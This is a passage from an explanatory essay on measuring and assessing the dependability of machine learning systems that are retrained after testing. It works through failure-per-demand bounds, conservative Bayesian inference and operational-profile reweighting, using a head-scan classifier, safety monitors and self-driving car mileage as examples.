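# Measuring and Assessing the Dependability of Machine Learning Systems That Change After Testing

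## Dependability, measurement and assessment

Dependability is the degree to which people can justifiably rely on a system. It includes reliability, safety and availability, among other properties. Engineers have long assessed the dependability of aircraft controls, reactor protection systems and telephone exchanges by testing them, examining how they were built and monitoring them in use. Machine learning systems are harder to assess because their makers retrain them, replace parts of them or let them keep learning after testing, so the system in use may differ from the one that passed the tests.

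An invented but ordinary case begins in January, when a vendor tests a classifier for detecting bleeding in head scans, and it labels 98% of the test set correctly. In March the vendor retrains it on newer scans. In June a hospital asks whether its doctors may rely on it.

The hospital learns from the score that one model, in January, agreed with the reference labels on 98 of every 100 scans in one collection. It does not learn how the March model behaves, whether its own patients resemble the people in the test set, or whether the other 2% were missed bleeds or false alarms. Generalizing even slightly beyond the test set requires a separate calculation. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separate benchmark accuracy, which concerns the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider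 population of similar questions. *New Report* (2026), the announcement of that work by NIST, the US standards institute, states that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy does not measure how a model performs on the hospital's own patients. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) reports that many buyers have no evaluation staff of their own and so decide using numbers that look rigorous but give little information about where the system will fail for them.

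### The basic terms

The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which gives two definitions of dependability. The older one is the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", which stresses the need to justify trust. The newer one gives a criterion by which a system is dependable if it avoids failing more often, or more severely, than is acceptable. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. A system can fail while meeting its specification if the specification describes the job badly. For example, a classifier can fail on patients with metal implants while meeting a specification whose writers never thought of implants. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) likewise defines failure by its effect on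 the user. Someone who loses an article does not care whether the word processor had a bug or the manual left out a side effect.

In this vocabulary, reliability is continuity of correct service, availability is readiness for correct service, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences. A system can easily have one of these properties without another. For example, a classifier that goes offline every night has poor availability but may be reliable by day.

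A demand is one occasion on which the system must act, here one scan. The probability of failure per demand is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from its use. For some nuclear protection systems, which act only when a reactor gets into a potentially dangerous state, the required probability is 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies even though a fixed program given the same input in the same state does the same thing every time, because nobody knows which inputs will arrive or which of the untried ones would trigger a fault. AI agents, which plan and act through software tools, add uncertainty because they can succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on another. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an average success rate does not distinguish an agent that always fails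 on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

"Drawn at random from its use" brings in the operational profile, which is how often each kind of demand occurs in actual use. Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, adapt the probability of failure per demand to classifiers and argue that assessors should model the profile explicitly. If a fraction $p_i$ of demands is of kind $i$, and the system fails on a fraction $f_i$ of those, then

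$$\text{probability of failure per demand} = \sum_i p_i f_i.$$

Suppose the classifier errs on 1% of scans from new scanners and 11% of scans from old ones. A test set with nine new-scanner scans for every old-scanner scan gives an error rate of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.02, which corresponds to January's 98% accuracy. A hospital that takes half its scans on old machines would get an error rate of 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.06, three times as high, with the same model.

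The last term, version, means one fixed configuration of the whole system, including model weights, prompts, tools, filters and memory. A change to any of these makes a new version, even if the product keeps its name. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) call for measured results for the configuration that people will use. After any change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow, they also want a record of the change and a retest of the affected parts. The older taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues similarly classifies every modification during use as maintenance, and maintenance as a form of development. By that definition, the March retraining put the classifier back into development.

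### Measurement and assessment

A measurement gives a value for a property of behaviour already observed, such as the error rate on a test set. An assessment is a reasoned judgement about how dependable a system will be in a stated use. It combines measurements with other evidence from the system's design, its development process, and experience with it or its predecessors.

The same measurement can be used to judge past dependability and to predict future dependability. *Fault tolerance and resilience* (Strigini, 2012) gives the example of availability figures for a computer workstation. The figures are enough to decide whether the supplier owes money under a penalty clause in its contract. They are also a reasonable forecast of future availability, but only if the workstation's tasks and surroundings stay much the same, and someone has to justify that assumption.

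The distinction between measurement and assessment took shape in research on software dependability in the 1990s, much of it at City University in London. In *Rigorously assessing software reliability and safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) criticise how industry judged critical software. Companies checked whether developers had followed a recommended process and, if a client wanted a probability, supplied one by "engineering judgement". Strigini and Fenton do not formally define the two terms, but they use "measurement" for obtaining data and "assessment" for making predictions from that data and whatever else the assessor knows.

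Their worked example shows how much the "whatever else" can matter. The requirement is a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 demands. Before testing, the assessor assigns probabilities to the plausible failure rates, based for instance on how earlier products of the same process turned out. The total probability of the rates above the limit is the risk that the product is too unreliable. The product then passes 10,000 tests, and the assessor uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities on this evidence.

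| Development process | Expected failure rate before tests | Risk before tests | Expected failure rate after 10,000 passed tests | Risk after tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mediocre" | 9 in 100,000 | 21% | 3 in 100,000 | 5% |
| "Improved" | 3 in 100,000 | 5% | 2 in 100,000 | 1% |

The starting spreads are arbitrary illustrations, so the pattern matters more than the figures. Both products have the same test record, yet one is five times as likely as the other to miss the requirement. The better process reduces that likelihood about as much as the tests do, since the second product is about as likely to miss the requirement before testing as the first is afterwards. Classical statistics does not take this knowledge of the development process into account. Strigini and Fenton remark that, after the same number of passed tests, it gives the same confidence bound to a program by the best developers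 on the market and to one by unskilled amateurs.

Littlewood and Strigini review the evidence an assessor might combine: tests under operational conditions, the quality of the development process, static analysis (examining a program without running it) and the known reliability of components. They find that hardly anyone has shown how much a good process improves reliability. The safety software of the Sizewell nuclear reactor in Britain underwent what was probably the largest static analysis of its kind at that time, but some parts of the program were too complex for the tool, and experts had to use their informed judgement to decide how much the whole exercise should count in the safety case.

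Writers use "measurement" and "assessment" in different senses, so a reader has to check which sense an author intends. *Evaluation*, an entry by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues in the TAILOR handbook on trustworthy AI, lists assessment, testing and measurement as synonyms. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, tells developers to measure how reliable their software is and in the next line calls the same act an assessment. In the international safety standard IEC 61508, as quoted in Omron's *What Is Functional Safety Assessment?*, an assessment is a judgement by competent and independent people of how far a project has met the standard's requirements. In ecology, *Measuring and assessing resilience* (2016) distinguishes assessment, the search for understanding, from measurement, which is repeatable quantification. NIST plans to give part of a draft standard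 on AI testing to the differences between terms such as "evaluation" and "testing", which suggests that the vocabulary has not settled.

The 1990s work mostly dealt with programs that their makers finish, test and then leave alone. By 2007 some of the same researchers were worrying about systems that evolve. At a workshop of ReSIST, a European research network on resilient computing, Bernardeschi, Bokor and colleagues (2007), in *From resilience-building to resilience-scaling technologies*, called for a move from assessment before deployment to continuous assessment in operation, arguing that current systems grow out of earlier ones. A respondent from the space company Astrium (2007) asked how to assess software together with its data, "especially changing data", a problem similar to the hospital's. Strigini later wrote that existing techniques cope reasonably well with fairly closed and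 unchanging systems but fall short as systems become more open and change without new work by their designers.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the retrained classifier reads 50 scans in April and gets every one right. The measured failure rate is zero, and the measurement is sound, but it does not justify the assessment that the classifier does not fail. A classifier that errs on 2% of scans would read 50 without an error more than a third of the time (0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.36), so the April record barely distinguishes a flawless model from one no better than January's. A longer run without errors would support a tighter bound on the failure rate.

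A long test run without failures does not always increase confidence, though. Littlewood describes a model of an argument from testing in which more than 17,000 failure-free test cases *lower* an assessor's confidence that a program fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, from 0.99583 to 0.66803. The result depends on the oracle, which is whatever the testers use to judge whether an output is right (for the hospital, the reference labels). A clean record could mean that the program is very good, or that the oracle cannot detect failures, however bad the program is. As the run gets longer, the assessor becomes more suspicious of the oracle. An assessor who thinks that faulty oracles and faulty programs tend to go together will then trust the program less as well. This happens only for some starting beliefs, and Littlewood was not sure that it would occur in practice, but saw no good reason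 to rule it out.

Conversely, a poor score may not matter. Suppose a rival classifier gets 80% on a public benchmark because it fails on every scan of a child, and these scans make up a fifth of the benchmark. The 80% is a correct measurement, but the hospital treats only adults, so children's scans have zero weight in the sum above. The hospital could reasonably assess the rival as highly dependable for its own use. Rabanser and colleagues write that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its envelope, the range of conditions it is meant for. Ordinary software is similar. Littlewood cites a study of large IBM systems by Adams, who found that more than 60% of the faults were "5000-year" bugs, meaning that each appeared on average once in 5,000 years of operation. The systems held thousands of such faults and were still acceptably reliable.

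The favourable assessment requires a good reason to believe the word "only". Strigini grants that a benchmark can be unfair to a system if it includes troubles the system never meets in service, but still finds the result useful because it gives at least some information about what happens when the unexpected occurs. An injured child arriving in the emergency department at night would be one such unexpected event. The hospital can discount the benchmark score as long as it can vouch for which patients arrive, so an assessment has to state the use it is for.

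### The inference and its premises

To get an answer in June from January's score, the hospital has to infer that the system will fail on about the same share of demands at the hospital as it did on the demands that testers observed. This inference needs four premises.

1. **The testers scored the outcomes correctly.** Their labels were right, and what they counted as a failure is what the hospital would count as one.
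2. **They observed enough demands.** Fifty scans cannot support a claim about one failure in a thousand.
3. **The demands they observed resemble those of use.** The kinds of scan occurred in the test in roughly the proportions of the hospital's operational profile, and scans of each kind were about as difficult.
4. **The system in use is the one they tested.** It is the same version, down to its filters and settings.

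If one of these premises is false, a conclusion can be wrong even when the records are accurate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about self-driving cars. People compare companies using crash reports and counts of disengagements, which are occasions when the automated system gives up control. The paper names four mismatches between such data and the claims based on them: the recorded event may not reflect safety, the counts may lack a common measure of exposure such as miles driven, the roads may differ, and companies may log different things. The first and last bear on premise 1, the second on premise 2 and the third on premise 3. None concerns a change in the car's own software between the record and the claim, which premise 4 covers.

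Premise 4 has been false for the hospital since March, and more care over the labels or the choice of scans in January's test would not change that. Littlewood and Strigini report that the UK nuclear industry has taken the strictest view of such cases, treating any changed program as a new one whose reliability must be demonstrated from scratch. Under that rule, evidence for a classifier that its vendor retrains every quarter would have to be collected again four times a year, perhaps with too few scans in between to support any useful claim.

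## From failure-free trials to a claim about reliability

Suppose the vendor freezes the classifier, and the hospital tests it on scans drawn at random from those it takes. The hospital is then testing the same system it uses, under conditions that resemble use. It still has to score the outcomes correctly and test the classifier on enough scans.

### How many demands are enough

Let $x$ be the system's unknown probability of failure per demand. If the demands are independent, so that the outcome of one does not alter the chances on the next, the system gets through $n$ of them without failing with probability $(1-x)^n$. That probability shrinks as $n$ grows, so a long clean record counts against large values of $x$. By convention, statisticians reject every value that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

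$$(1-x)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad x = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ demands without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about $3/n$. For April's run of 50 scans without a failure, the bound is 3/50, or 6%. Supporting a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands, the level required of some nuclear protection systems, takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. If the system fails on one demand in the run, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the same claim requires about 47,000 demands.

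Classical confidence of 95% means that if the failure rate were worse than the bound, a failure-free record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from a 95% probability that the claim is true. The same record also supports different bounds at different confidence levels. In Littlewood's example, 4,602 failure-free demands support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, below 1 in 2,000 with 90%, or below about 1 in 6,700 with 50%. A bound therefore means little without its confidence level, and Littlewood asks whether anyone would board a plane if the regulator were 0.1% confident that its flight control software met the target.

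An assessor who does want the probability that a claim is true has to start, as Strigini and Fenton's assessor did, from a prior, the spread of probabilities over $x$ before the test. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ successes the updated density is $(n+1)(1-x)^n$, and the probability that the next $m$ demands also succeed is

$$\int_0^1 (1-x)^m\,(n+1)(1-x)^n\,dx = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

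With $m = n$ this is $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, just over one half. A system that has handled 30,000 demands without a failure has about an even chance of handling 30,000 more. For a 95% chance of continuing without a failure, the future run can be at most about a nineteenth as long as the past one, which is about 1,600 demands in this case.

### Where testing runs out

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied a continuous-time version of this result to the most critical software. The most frequently quoted requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in $10^9$ hours for civil airliners. An assessor who knows nothing else about a program and wants even odds that it will run for $10^9$ hours without failing must first watch it run that long without failing, about 114,000 years. The requirement is reasonable because, by their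 calculation, it still leaves about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft is likely to carry many such systems.

Even when testers fix faults as they find them, they must test for much longer than the average time to failure they can claim. Littlewood and Strigini examined the test record of one command and control system. After 40 failures, its total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times, so each improvement required proportionally more testing than the last. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, while the remaining faults rarely cause failures and so take longer to find. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and becoming confident that it hasn't takes another long run.

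Littlewood and Strigini then considered the other evidence an assessor might use. If a development method has succeeded in all of $n$ earlier projects, its probability of succeeding in the next is $(n+1)/(n+2)$ on a uniform prior, so a perfect record over ten projects still leaves a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target. Separate teams can write several versions of a program so that one could work when another failed, but in experiments the versions tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, they later recalled their conclusion that even a combination of such evidence would fall short of some real requirements, "often by several orders of magnitude".

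The argument is about what anyone can demonstrate before a system enters service. The Airbus A320 family, whose computerized flight controls were at the centre of the original controversy, proved to have a low accident rate, but this was known only after years of flying. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Testing can demonstrate more modest targets. At 99% confidence the bound is about $4.6/n$, so a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes some 46,000 failure-free demands, which can be simulated for a protection system.

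Self-driving cars became the standard example in 2016, when Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the classical bound to them. American roads saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to drive without a death before anyone could claim, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

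In a mailing-list exchange quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025), the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400 years "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that a car is safe enough to be *allowed* on the road in such numbers. Determining whether a car already on the road in large numbers has proved safe is a different, easier problem.

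Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has since driven the RAND distance. It had driven 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026), and Alphabet's chief executive said the total had passed 300 million by late October (观点新媒体, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026). At the 50 million miles a quarter reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo covers the RAND distance about every 16 months. Tesla announced in December that its own robotaxis had driven 10 million miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether these included supervised driving.

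The RAND demonstration requires enough miles, no deaths on those miles, and the same unchanging car for all of them. Waymo bases its safety case on events more frequent than deaths, so it needs fewer miles. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles recorded earlier.

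### Conservative Bayesian inference

With Bayes' theorem, assessors can use what engineers knew about the car before it drove its first mile, which the RAND calculation leaves out. But the usual method requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible range of failure rates. Most assessors cannot justify that much detail, so they tend to pick a mathematically convenient curve, and when a test produces few failures or none, the result can depend heavily on the curve's shape. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City University and their colleagues have developed since about 2011, requires the assessor to specify much less.

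The assessor states one belief that the evidence can support: confidence $\theta$ that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$. This $\varepsilon$ is stricter than the bound $p$ that the assessor hopes to claim, and is usually the engineers' target. Infinitely many priors are consistent with this belief. Each gives a level of confidence in the bound $p$ after it is updated on $n$ demands without failure, and the assessor reports the lowest.

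To find the lowest, imagine an opponent who may distribute the probability in any way that respects the stated belief. A share $\theta$ has to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. The opponent puts all of it at $\varepsilon$, because within that range a clean record is least likely there and so does the least to support the system. The rest, $1-\theta$, has to lie above $\varepsilon$. Any of it between $\varepsilon$ and $p$ would count in favour of the claim, so the opponent moves it past $p$, but only just past, since the mildest of the unacceptable failure rates is the one most likely to produce a clean record. Bayes' theorem then gives

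$$\text{confidence that } x \le p \;=\; \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

A safety monitor is a simple subsystem that detects hazards and triggers a safe action. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident ($\theta = 0.9$) that a monitor fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands ($\varepsilon = 0.00001$) and wants to claim that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000 ($p = 0.0001$).

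| Demands without failure | $\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n$ | $(1-\theta)(1-p)^n$ | Worst-case confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.814 | 0.037 | 95.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.667 | 0.005 | 99.3% |

Confidence reaches 95% after about 8,300 demands, compared with 30,000 for the classical bound, although the two percentages mean different things. Zhao and colleagues make the same comparison for cars. An assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, well over RAND's 275 million.

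No number of failure-free trials supports a bound stricter than $\varepsilon$, because the assessor has not specified how the probability is spread below $\varepsilon$, and the worst-case prior can place all of it at $\varepsilon$ itself. Failures also make a claim harder to support. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has been involved in 43 deaths and ask how many miles would support a claim that it is 20% safer than human drivers. The classical method requires about 5 billion, and theirs, with $\theta = 0.9$, about 79 billion. Once deaths have occurred, the worst-case prior is one under which a car that meets its target is almost perfectly safe, so 43 deaths are strong evidence that this car missed the target.

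The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound is different from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who uses the first prior to calculate the expected failure rate gets an answer that is too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive another worst case for the probability that the next $m$ demands all succeed. They stress that these priors, which put all the probability on a few points, are the least favourable ones consistent with what the assessor was willing to state, and don't represent what the assessor believes.

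### Demands that are not independent

All the formulas so far multiply one factor of $(1-x)$ for each demand, which is correct only if the demands are independent. A hospital that scans the same patient five times in a week learns little more than it would from one scan. Software often fails on clusters of similar inputs, and can also process long runs of easy ones without failing.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow for this with one extra number, $\lambda$, the probability that a failure on one demand is followed by a failure on the next. The probability of $n$ successes in a row becomes

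$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If $\lambda = x$, a failure does not make the next one more likely, and the formula reduces to $(1-x)^n$. If $\lambda = 1$, the system either fails every time or never, and the probability of seeing no failures is $1-x$ however long the test. A system that just misses a required maximum failure probability of 1 in 10,000 could then have about a 0.9999 chance of passing every test.

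Nobody expects a real system to be so extreme, but the assessor may be unable to rule it out. Salako and Zhao considered three hypothetical assessors who began between 60% and 83% confident that a system met a bound of 1 in 10,000. Each assigned a 5% probability to positive correlation between successive outcomes and 5% to negative correlation. At first their worst-case confidence rose almost as fast as if they had assumed independence. Then it slowed, peaked and fell towards zero as the failure-free trials accumulated. The possibility of negative correlation, in which failures and successes tend to alternate, had no visible effect. Any nonzero probability of positive correlation eventually brings worst-case confidence down.

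The fall occurs because, as the clean run gets longer, correlation between outcomes becomes the better explanation for it, and correlation is compatible with a bad system. If demands are independent, even a very reliable system will almost certainly fail at some point in a long enough test, whereas a system whose outcomes are perfectly correlated may never fail in the test. A system with no faults never fails either. An assessor who can justify some probability that the system has no faults therefore has a favourable explanation for a clean run of any length. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which the two calculations then agree much better, even for very long tests. A more practical remedy is to make the demands closer to independent, for instance by resetting a protection system between trials or by spreading the hospital's scans over many patients, machines and days.

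### Records that hide what went wrong

People can disagree about what counts as a failure. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard". Three cars had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing collided, as Sataua reports, so these events would count as successes if only crashes were counted as failures.

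Even with an agreed definition, scoring can require a good deal of work to reconstruct what would have happened. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If it allows the manoeuvre, what happens next usually shows whether that was right. If it brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been pointless, so someone has to simulate what the car and surrounding traffic would have done otherwise. The paper's invented log of 50,000 decisions contains two false alarms, two missed hazards and 49,996 correct decisions.

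Many real logs would record only the total of four failures. Although conservative Bayesian inference takes the worst case, Salako and Muhammad show that using such a total is safe only until a failure occurs. With no failures, assessors with and without details of failure types need exactly the same number of successes. After one failure, the assessor without those details gets the more optimistic answer.

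Suppose the assessor knows from the log that the failure was a false alarm, but has stated only a tiny minimum for the *total* failure probability. The opponent may then suppose that a monitor good enough to meet its target never raises false alarms and fails only by missing hazards. The false alarm must then have come from a bad monitor, so confidence drops to zero and no later run of successes can restore it. If the assessor can also justify a minimum for each type of failure separately, confidence does recover, but slowly. In one calculation, after about $9 \times 10^{11}$ decisions without failure and then a single failure, it takes some $10^{13}$ further successes to restore 95% confidence. An assessor who knows that a failure occurred, but not its type, calculates that about a thousandth as many are needed.

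The infinite gap comes from allowing for a monitor with literally no false alarms, a possibility few engineers would take seriously, and the failure rates in these examples are illustrative, not calibrated to real vehicles. But the reason for the error applies more widely. A worst-case guarantee holds only for the evidence and statistical model the assessor uses, so leaving out a relevant detail can hide the worst case. Where the types of failure are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible split, such as two false alarms, one of each, or two missed hazards, and reporting the lowest confidence. Their model still assumes every label is correct, so it does not account for doubts about the scoring itself.

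### How far to trust the prior confidence

An obvious objection to conservative Bayesian inference is that its answer depends on $\theta$, which comes from somebody's judgement. For the safety monitor above, changing $\theta$ alone changes the answer substantially.

| Prior confidence $\theta$ | Confidence after 10,000 successes | After 30,000 | Successes needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95.7% | 99.3% | 8,300 |
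| 0.5 | 71.1% | 93.7% | 32,700 |
| 0.1 | 21.5% | 62.3% | 57,100 |

Two honest assessors could arrive at 96% and 21% from the same 10,000 successes. Strigini accepts this, writing in the exchange Chambers quotes that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it".

The reply is that other Bayesian methods also depend on prior assumptions, but make them harder to see. Before the test, the uniform prior gives the monitor only a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting its requirement, although it looks neutral. That probability still reaches 95% after about 30,000 successes, sooner than for the conservative assessor who starts at even odds. This is because the uniform prior puts nearly all the remaining probability on failure rates like 10% or 50%, which a few dozen successes can rule out, and hardly any on rates just above the limit. That assumption is not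 based on evidence about the monitor. When $\theta$ and $\varepsilon$ are written down, a regulator can ask where they came from and recalculate with less generous values.

An explicit assumption can still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing an initial estimate of $\theta$ on what fraction of similar past systems that passed similar checks turned out to be as good as their makers believed. They expect the strongest grounds for $\theta$ to come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, since nobody can yet prove a large learned component correct. Formal procedures for questioning experts can make the judgement more consistent and easier to audit, but they do not uncover a true value of $\theta$.

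The history of expert claims is sobering. In his talk Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that the intensive and expensive analyses behind claims of extreme safety are "so often wrong", even when the best people carry them out honestly. He offers an illustration. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, while 10% prove much worse, at 1 in 100. A passenger on a new type, who cannot know which sort it is, accepts a risk of

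$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-3},$$

or about 1 in 1,000, ten thousand times the certified figure. The percentages are invented, but the structure of the sum is what matters. Almost all the risk comes from the chance that the analysis was wrong, so making the good designs better still would hardly change it.

In *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025) cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a recent case in which an accepted safety claim proved wrong in operation. They argue that a reasonable bound on the accident probability during early service is much higher than the one regulators have accepted, and that it falls as the system operates without accidents or other surprises. In the airliner example, even if nobody knows how unsafe a bad design would be, the worst-case risk after 1,000 uneventful flights is about 4 in 100,000 per flight.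 This supports introducing new systems into service gradually.

Designers can also reduce the initial risk with a fall-back argument, which shows that the system would be moderately safe even if the main claim were false. If they could show that even a bad airliner type has an accident probability of at most 1 in 10,000, the passenger's risk on the first flight would drop from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. Strigini thinks regulators are right to like such arguments, which would be superfluous under a rule that treats the main claim as certain.

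Assessors can judge how much to doubt a claim partly from how often similar claims have failed. Strigini (2023) urged them to study these failure rates by type of system and type of claim, and to draw on mature fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A new type of learned component may have few comparable products with a long enough history, which would leave an assessor little basis for a $\theta$ as high as 0.9.

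## From test conditions to conditions of use

Suppose the vendor has scored every outcome correctly and tested the frozen classifier on thousands of scans. The bounds in the last section then hold for scans like those in the test. If the vendor collected its scans somewhere else, the hospital still has to work out what the results imply for its own patients.

### Reweighting the test results

As in the earlier example of old and new scanners, the overall failure rate depends on how often each kind of demand occurs and how often the system fails on it. The frequencies vary by hospital, but the failure rates depend mainly on the classifier, so a hospital can combine the vendor's failure rates with its own frequencies. For example, if the classifier errs on 1% of easy scans and 10% of hard ones, the hospital can weight those rates by its own proportions of easy and hard scans.

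| Setting | Share of hard scans | Calculation | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's test | 50% | 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% | 5.5% |
| Routine clinic | 5% | 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% | 1.45% |
| Trauma centre | 80% | 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% | 8.2% |

The trauma centre's error rate per scan would be almost six times the clinic's, and both would differ from the rate in the vendor's test. If $h$ is the share of hard scans, the overall error rate is $1\% + 9\% \times h$. A hospital that can tolerate a 3% error rate therefore needs to know only whether hard scans make up less than about 22% of its scans, which is easier to establish than the exact share.

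The vendor has to publish results for each kind of scan. A second classifier that errs on 5.5% of easy scans and 5.5% of hard scans would get the same overall score in this test, but it would be much worse for the clinic and better for the trauma centre.

The vendor also has to test enough scans of each kind. If only 50 of its 1,000 test scans were hard, the trauma centre's estimate of 8.2% would depend almost entirely on those 50 and be uncertain by nearly 7 percentage points either way. With 500 hard scans, the uncertainty would shrink to about 2 points. A test set with the clinic's mix of patients would therefore give a precise estimate for the clinic but not for the trauma centre.

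In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (2019), O'Brien, Goble and colleagues checked how well reweighting predicts performance. They trained a neural network to move a simulated robot to a goal without hitting a moving obstacle, then ran 100,000 tests with the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the goal's position spread evenly over their ranges. The robot succeeded in 90.35% of tests, stopped short of the goal without causing harm in 4.18%, and hit the obstacle in 5.47%. They divided the range of conditions into 1,000 cells, calculated the rate of each outcome in each cell, and reweighted the cells to predict performance under four other mixes of conditions. One mix concentrated on the slow obstacles and distant goals that had caused the failures. In 100,000 new simulations of each mix, every prediction came within 2 percentage points of the observed rate.

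Knowing where failures occur also lets an operator avoid them. All the collisions happened when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away, so O'Brien and colleagues capped the goal distance given to the network just below that value. Collisions fell to 0.007%. The robot also reached the real goal more often than before, because it usually kept moving past the capped one.

The simulation suited the method unusually well. Three numbers described everything the experimenters considered relevant about a scenario, the experimenters knew the new frequencies exactly, and every cell contained at least one test. Frequencies can sometimes come from public records. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using weather data for a car tested in Palo Alto and destined for Seattle. But they say that any such list of conditions only partly describes an image, because countless different pictures fit a label like "a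 tree in the rain".

The hospital's hard scans may therefore be harder than the vendor's. Reweighting does not correct for this, because it adjusts only for the mix of kinds of scan, not for differences within a kind. If patients at the trauma centre move more during scanning and the classifier errs on 20% of their hard scans, the overall error rate is 16.2%, twice the reweighted prediction.

### Combining a profile with local robustness

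An assessor can reduce those differences by making the kinds narrower. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a reliability assessment model for classifiers that extends the earlier model by Zhao and colleagues. Its kinds are tiny cells in the space of possible inputs, each holding a group of nearly identical inputs. Such cells help with a known weakness of machine learning. A classifier can label an image correctly and then mislabel a copy with changes too small for a person to notice, and testing only the original image would miss that failure.

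The assessment has four steps.

1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. This relies on an observation about real image collections, in which images with different labels lie at least some minimum distance apart.
2. Estimate how often use will produce an input from each cell. Dong and colleagues place a smooth bump on every data point in a sample meant to represent use, and add up the bumps to get a density over the whole space.
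3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count the share that the classifier mislabels. This measures its local robustness.
4. Multiply each cell's frequency by its failure rate and add the products, carrying the uncertainty in both through to an upper bound.

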